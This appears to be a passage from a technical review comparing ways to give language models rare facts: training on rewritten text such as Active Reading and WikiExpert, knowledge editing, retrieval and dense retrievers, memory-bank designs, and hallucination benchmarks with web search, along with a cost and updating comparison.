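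$$p+(1-\rho)^2,\qquad \rho=e^{\lambda(\rho-1)}$$

Here p is the share of connections that the source states directly, which is tiny if there are many entities. The average number of stated relations leading from each entity is λ, and ρ is the probability that chains starting from an entity soon run out. The model can eventually learn about 63% of the connections if λ is 2, which makes ρ about 0.20, and about 88% if λ is 3.

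This explains why the gains level off, and why rewriting can't supply a fact that the source neither states nor implies. But it doesn't explain isolated facts such as birthdays well, because it assumes that a model learns any relation from a single statement, which is far from what happened in the experiments with invented biographies. For a birthday, rewriting probably helps mainly by repeating the date in many different wordings.

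### One award winner, from the page to the training text

In Lin and colleagues' method, Active Reading, the model chooses how to rewrite each document. One of their test questions was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The answer, Michio Sugeno, appears on one line of a list of winners.

In the first stage, the researchers tell the model that they are studying for a trivia competition. They ask it to write questions covering everything on the page, and then a general study strategy for each kind of question. In the second stage, the model applies each strategy to the page separately, which produces many different texts. The table compares this with two simpler methods, using made-up examples of what each could produce.

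| Method | What the model writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | A paragraph with the same content in new words | "Recipients include John Hopfield in 2009 and Michio Sugeno in 2010." |
| Synthetic questions | Every question the page can answer, with short answers | "Who received the award in 2010? Michio Sugeno." |
| Active Reading | Text that follows a study strategy, such as placing the winners on a timeline | "Sugeno won the year after Hopfield and four years before Geoffrey Hinton." |

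The third example connects Sugeno to the winners a model is most likely to confuse with him. A second version of Active Reading leaves out the trivia competition and prompts the model only to find strategies for remembering the whole document.

Lin and colleagues generated about 4 billion words with each method and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the results. They started from the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. These articles make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia's 6 million, so each method produced roughly 670,000 words per article. A second trial used companies' financial reports.

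| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Questions about financial reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 4% |
| Original documents, repeated | 16% | 18% |
| Paraphrases | 26% | 44% |
| Synthetic questions | 48% | 44% |
| Active Reading, general | 63% | 66% |
| Active Reading, for trivia or finance | 66% | 61% |

The synthetic questions contained the answers to slightly more of the test questions than the Active Reading texts did, so missing answers don't explain the synthetic questions' lower score. The Active Reading texts varied more in wording, and the researchers attribute the difference in scores to this variety. That explanation is plausible but unproven, since the methods also differ in other ways, such as how much they connect one fact with another. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 66% when it wrote its own texts and 62% when a more capable 70-billion-parameter model wrote them.

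On the Wikipedia questions, the model trained with Active Reading scored 66%, the same as its base model when given the right article. That is a low standard, because the 70-billion-parameter assistant scored 91% when given the article.

### From a few thousand articles to all of Wikipedia

These models trained only on pages that contained the answers to the test questions. A developer who doesn't know what users will ask has to train on far more pages. When Lin and colleagues added rewritten versions of 4 and then 16 times as many articles, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially.

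Raising the learning rate 30-fold and mixing in much more other text restored the model's accuracy. In the most diluted run, texts about the original pages made up only 2.5% of the training data. The model still trained on them for the equivalent of 5,000 steps, as before, but spread over 200,000 steps. In moderately diluted runs, it gave plausible wrong answers, such as naming Hinton as the 2010 winner of the Rosenblatt award, but accuracy returned to its original level with further dilution.

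This is surprising, because Chang and colleagues' work on forgetting suggests that facts should be harder to learn when exposures are further apart. Lin and colleagues credit the ordinary pretraining text, which may restore a damaged ability or make the model better at absorbing new facts. But they increased the pretraining text and the rewritten Wikipedia text in equal amounts, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Training on other articles might also have taught the model how to recall facts of this kind, as the celebrity biographies did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

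They then rewrote all of Wikipedia into a trillion tokens, mixed these with a trillion tokens of pretraining text, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the mixture four times. The table compares the resulting model, WikiExpert, with others on SimpleQA and on two tests of better-known facts.

| Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 64.3% | 29.0% |
| WikiExpert 8B | 23.5% | 68.5% | 31.2% |
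| Llama 3.1 405B | 17.1% | 82.7% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 24.9% | 82.9% | 40.0% |

WikiExpert beat a model 50 times its size on obscure facts but remained far behind it on familiar ones. Rewriting a little-read article gives it far more text than it would have on the web, so rewriting should help most with obscure facts.

Still, WikiExpert failed more than three-quarters of SimpleQA. The 3,449 Wikipedia-based questions make up about 80% of the test, so even if all of WikiExpert's right answers were among them, it would have scored less than 30% on those questions, compared with 66% for the model whose training covered only the relevant pages. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model of this size can store all of Wikipedia, at least if it trains only on useful facts. Half of WikiExpert's training was on general web text, which may have considerably reduced how much it could store.

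The training also lowered WikiExpert's score on school mathematics problems from 54.4% to 48.6% and on a programming test from 48.0% to 39.4%. Its scores on eight other tests changed by no more than about three points.

### What new facts do to old ones

Fine-tuning on new facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones much more severely than this. Zucchet and colleagues taught small models one set of invented biographies, then fine-tuned them on new people. Within the first few hundred steps, accuracy on the original people collapsed, and it fell further when there were more new people. The models learned almost nothing about the new people during those steps, and began to learn about them only after much longer fine-tuning.

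The researchers then mixed biographies of the original people back into the fine-tuning data, a technique called replay. This helped the models recover the lost facts later, and fewer stayed lost at the end, but it did not prevent the initial collapse. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people caused no such damage, so the new names caused the collapse, not the change of training set itself.

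The study tested two explanations for why models forget old facts when trained on new ones. The first is that new names disturb the attention patterns a model uses to get from a name to its attributes, but those patterns hardly changed. The second is that the new facts overwrite old ones in the feed-forward layers. These layers work somewhat like a lookup table, with names as keys and attributes as values, and many entries share the same parameters. A tiny network with one feed-forward layer and no attention reproduced the main results, which supports the second explanation.

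Further training does more damage because the model is confidently wrong about unfamiliar people. If it assigns a probability of 0.1% to such a person's correct employer, the loss is about 6.9 nats, so the first updates are large. These updates have to undo a wrong association before they can store the right one, and they change parameters that other people's facts depend on.

These models were trained only on biographies, and the damage may be milder in a large model that has seen varied text. Lin and colleagues found that their smaller trials did not strictly need pretraining text in the mix, but their largest run did. Fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know also risks teaching it to guess.

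### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing aims to change one fact without retraining the model on a whole corpus. Yang and colleagues describe several approaches. Some fine-tune the model while limiting how much it can change. Others try to find the parameters that hold a fact and update only those. Still others store the edits outside the model and add them to the prompt when it answers.

Editing a fact should also change whatever follows from it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a person's work city depends on her employer, so if a model trained on them is edited to change Anya Forger's employer, her work city should change too. But an edit to one association may leave the old city in place. Deductive closure training tries to address this by having the model work out the consequences of an edit, then training it on both the edit and those consequences.

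Edits can also damage each other as they build up. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied edits one after another with two methods that change selected parameters. The models gradually lost earlier edits and some of their general ability, then broke down abruptly. This fits Zucchet and colleagues' account, in which facts share parameters and each new fact disturbs some of the others. Editing is therefore better suited to making a few corrections than to adding millions of rare facts.

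### Looking facts up

With retrieval, a model doesn't need to have stored a fact in its weights to answer a question about it. A search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, so the model only has to read the answer. A passage that appears once in the index is as easy to read as one that appears a thousand times, provided the search finds it.

Kandpal and colleagues gave their models Wikipedia paragraphs along with the questions, and accuracy rose most on questions with few relevant pretraining documents. Ovadia and colleagues found that retrieval did better than fine-tuning, both on facts from pretraining and on new ones. According to Yang and colleagues, Ovadia's team also trained models on paraphrases of Wikipedia articles and saw no consistent improvement. That training used much less text than later trials of rewriting did, so the comparison doesn't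 show how retrieval would fare against the best current training methods.

Other evidence suggests that looking facts up would still beat further training on short questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, where errors in the test make a score much above 97% impossible. WikiExpert, after its extra training, scored 23.5% from memory.

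The gap between models is also smaller when they can search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the benchmark's closed-book questions and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31%. On the search tasks, they scored 84% and 73%. The two sets of tasks differ, so the scores don't measure how much search helped either model.

Retrieved passages can also mislead a model about facts it would have recalled correctly. Mallen and colleagues therefore retrieved passages only for questions about unpopular subjects, those with page views below a threshold set separately for each relation. For the strongest GPT-3 model they tested, this worked better than retrieving passages for every question or for none.

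Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of questions about popular subjects and 15% of those about unpopular ones from memory, and half of each kind with retrieval. Given 400 questions about popular subjects and 600 about unpopular ones, it answers 370 correctly from memory alone, 500 if it always uses retrieval, and 580 if it uses retrieval only for unpopular subjects.

The rule can still fail on obscure facts about well-known subjects. For example, a hypothetical novelist, Orla Venn, could pass the threshold even if her birthplace is obscure. The model would then have to give her birthplace from memory, which is least reliable for obscure facts.

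### Search programs that miss rare names

Search programs can also struggle with rare subjects. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds. BM25, an older method, looks for words that a passage shares with the question and gives more weight to those that occur in few passages. Dense retrievers are neural networks that turn questions and passages into lists of numbers and pick the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. They can match a question with a passage that uses different words, but they have to learn from training text what each name stands for.

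The table shows how often at least one of the top ten passages contained the answer to a PopQA question. Long-tail subjects have a frequency between 10 and 100, and frequent ones above 10,000.

| Search method | Long-tail | Infrequent | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Contriever (dense) | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed (dense, larger) | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| RPDR (dense, with extra training) | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |

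NV-Embed, a dense retriever, found the answer for nine out of ten frequent subjects but for little more than half of the rarest. Using an ordinary dense retriever therefore reintroduces some of the frequency problem that retrieval was supposed to solve. Among the methods without extra training, BM25 did best on the rarest subjects, probably because unusual names work very well as search terms. BM25's advantage largely disappeared on a second set of questions, EntityQuestions.

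RPDR improves Contriever by training it on generated questions about rare subjects. Zhang and colleagues converted each question to numbers and tried to reconstruct the original wording from them. They kept only the questions they could reconstruct well, on the theory that these would be easier to learn from. Training on randomly selected questions gave 66.8% on the long-tail questions, which already beats BM25, and selecting questions by how well they could be reconstructed added another 7.7 points.

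The gain was smaller on EntityQuestions, where RPDR scored 54.6% on long-tail subjects, compared with 49.3% for the best of the other methods. RPDR's generated questions closely follow PopQA's format, so the PopQA result may somewhat overstate how well it works. RPDR helped most with simple names that are easy to mix up, such as Popes John X and John XIX, but still did poorly on names with unusual spellings. Sending each question to either RPDR or BM25, depending on the name, improved the results further.

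### Separate parameters or databases for rare facts

Some developers build the fact store into pretraining. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), from Apple, combines a small model with a large bank of additional parameters, arranged in levels from general to specific. For each text, the model fetches only the blocks of the bank that match the topic. If the blocks at level l have s_l parameters each, the sizes of the whole bank and of the part in use are

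$$\text{bank}=\sum_{l} 16^{l}s_l,\qquad \text{in use}=\sum_{l} s_l$$

With four levels and a million parameters per block, the bank has about 70 billion parameters, but the model uses only 4 million of them at a time. A fourth-level block is trained 65,536 times less often than the small model, and only on texts about similar topics, so common text has little opportunity to overwrite what it stores. The design applies the interference account of forgetting by protecting rare facts between exposures, without adding exposures. Performance rose with every increase in the bank's size.

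Limited memory language models, another 2025 design, keep the facts in an ordinary database. The training text contains lookup commands at the points where facts occur, and the training loss leaves out the values that the database returns. The model learns when to look something up, and training does little to make it memorise the answer. A developer can then correct a fact by changing one database entry. But someone has to extract the facts from the text first, and the model still has to rely on its own memory for any fact the extraction misses.

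### When search does not prevent errors

Retrieval works well for short questions with one right answer. HalluHard tests longer answers, using 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups. Models have to cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming. An automated judge then looks up the source, in full text where possible, and counts the claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. A true claim with the wrong source therefore also counts as a hallucination.

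| Subject | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The GPT-5.2 figures are for the version that reasons before it answers. Search reduced both models' averages considerably, but the rate rose by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and by 3.3 points for Opus on programming. Those increases could be chance. The judge checked at most 1,500 legal claims per model, and the programming rate covers 600 whole responses, so each increase is little more than one standard error if the legal claims are independent. The evidence is firmer that roughly a third of claims still failed with search turned on. Newer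 models have since replaced both and may do better.

Most of the remaining failures were claims that the cited source didn't support. On research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still didn't support 51.6% of its claims. Fan and colleagues found that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they retrieved, so they often cited papers they hadn't read in full. GPT cited research papers more often than Claude, which relied more on encyclopedias, and this may explain why GPT's failure rate stayed higher.

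They also suggest a link to fact frequency. Many web pages repeat a paper's title, but its detailed findings often appear only in the paper itself. A model can therefore produce the right reference from memory and then make up the paper's contents. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 showed a similar difference within references, getting titles right far more often than page numbers.

In a separate trial without search, researchers asked models the same kinds of questions about little-known artworks and papers with fewer than 50 citations, and about artworks and papers that don't exist. Models abstained more often on the invented ones and gave more false answers about the real ones. This fits the idea that a faintly familiar name makes a model more likely to guess. The result conflicts with PhantomBench, where models treated invented concepts much like rare real ones, so the effect may depend on how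 the invented names are made.

### Cost, coverage and updating

Training on rewritten text requires all its computation in advance, while retrieval adds computation to every question. WikiExpert's additional training covered 8 trillion tokens, or about 4 × 10²³ operations for a model with 8 billion parameters. If retrieval adds 2,000 tokens to each prompt, a model of the same size needs about 3 × 10¹³ extra operations per question. Even if the training made answers just as accurate, it would use less computation than retrieval only after about 12 billion questions. For Yang and colleagues' 265 texts, the figure is about 1.4 million questions, not counting the computation GPT-4 used to write the passages or that needed to run a search index.

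| Approach | Facts it can cover | How to correct a fact | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting and further training | Those the source states or implies | Train again | Loss of some older facts and skills |
| Editing | A limited number of single facts | Make another edit | Damage that builds up with each edit |
| Retrieval | Those in the index, if the search finds them | Replace the document | Slower answers and misleading passages |

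The need to update facts favours retrieval even more than cost does. When a company changes its chief executive, a developer can replace one document in the index within minutes. A model that has learned the old name from hundreds of generated passages needs further training to learn the new one, and may still sometimes give the old name afterwards.

Lin and colleagues nevertheless see advantages in storing facts in a model's parameters. Search works best when the question names what to look for. If a user asks what several winners of the Rosenblatt award have in common, no single passage may contain the answer, but a model that had learned about each winner might be able to connect them. Lin and colleagues' results support this only weakly. On the full set of questions about financial reports, many of which require reasoning as well as recall, the model trained with Active Reading scored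 at most 27%, while the model without that training scored 44% with the right documents in its prompt.
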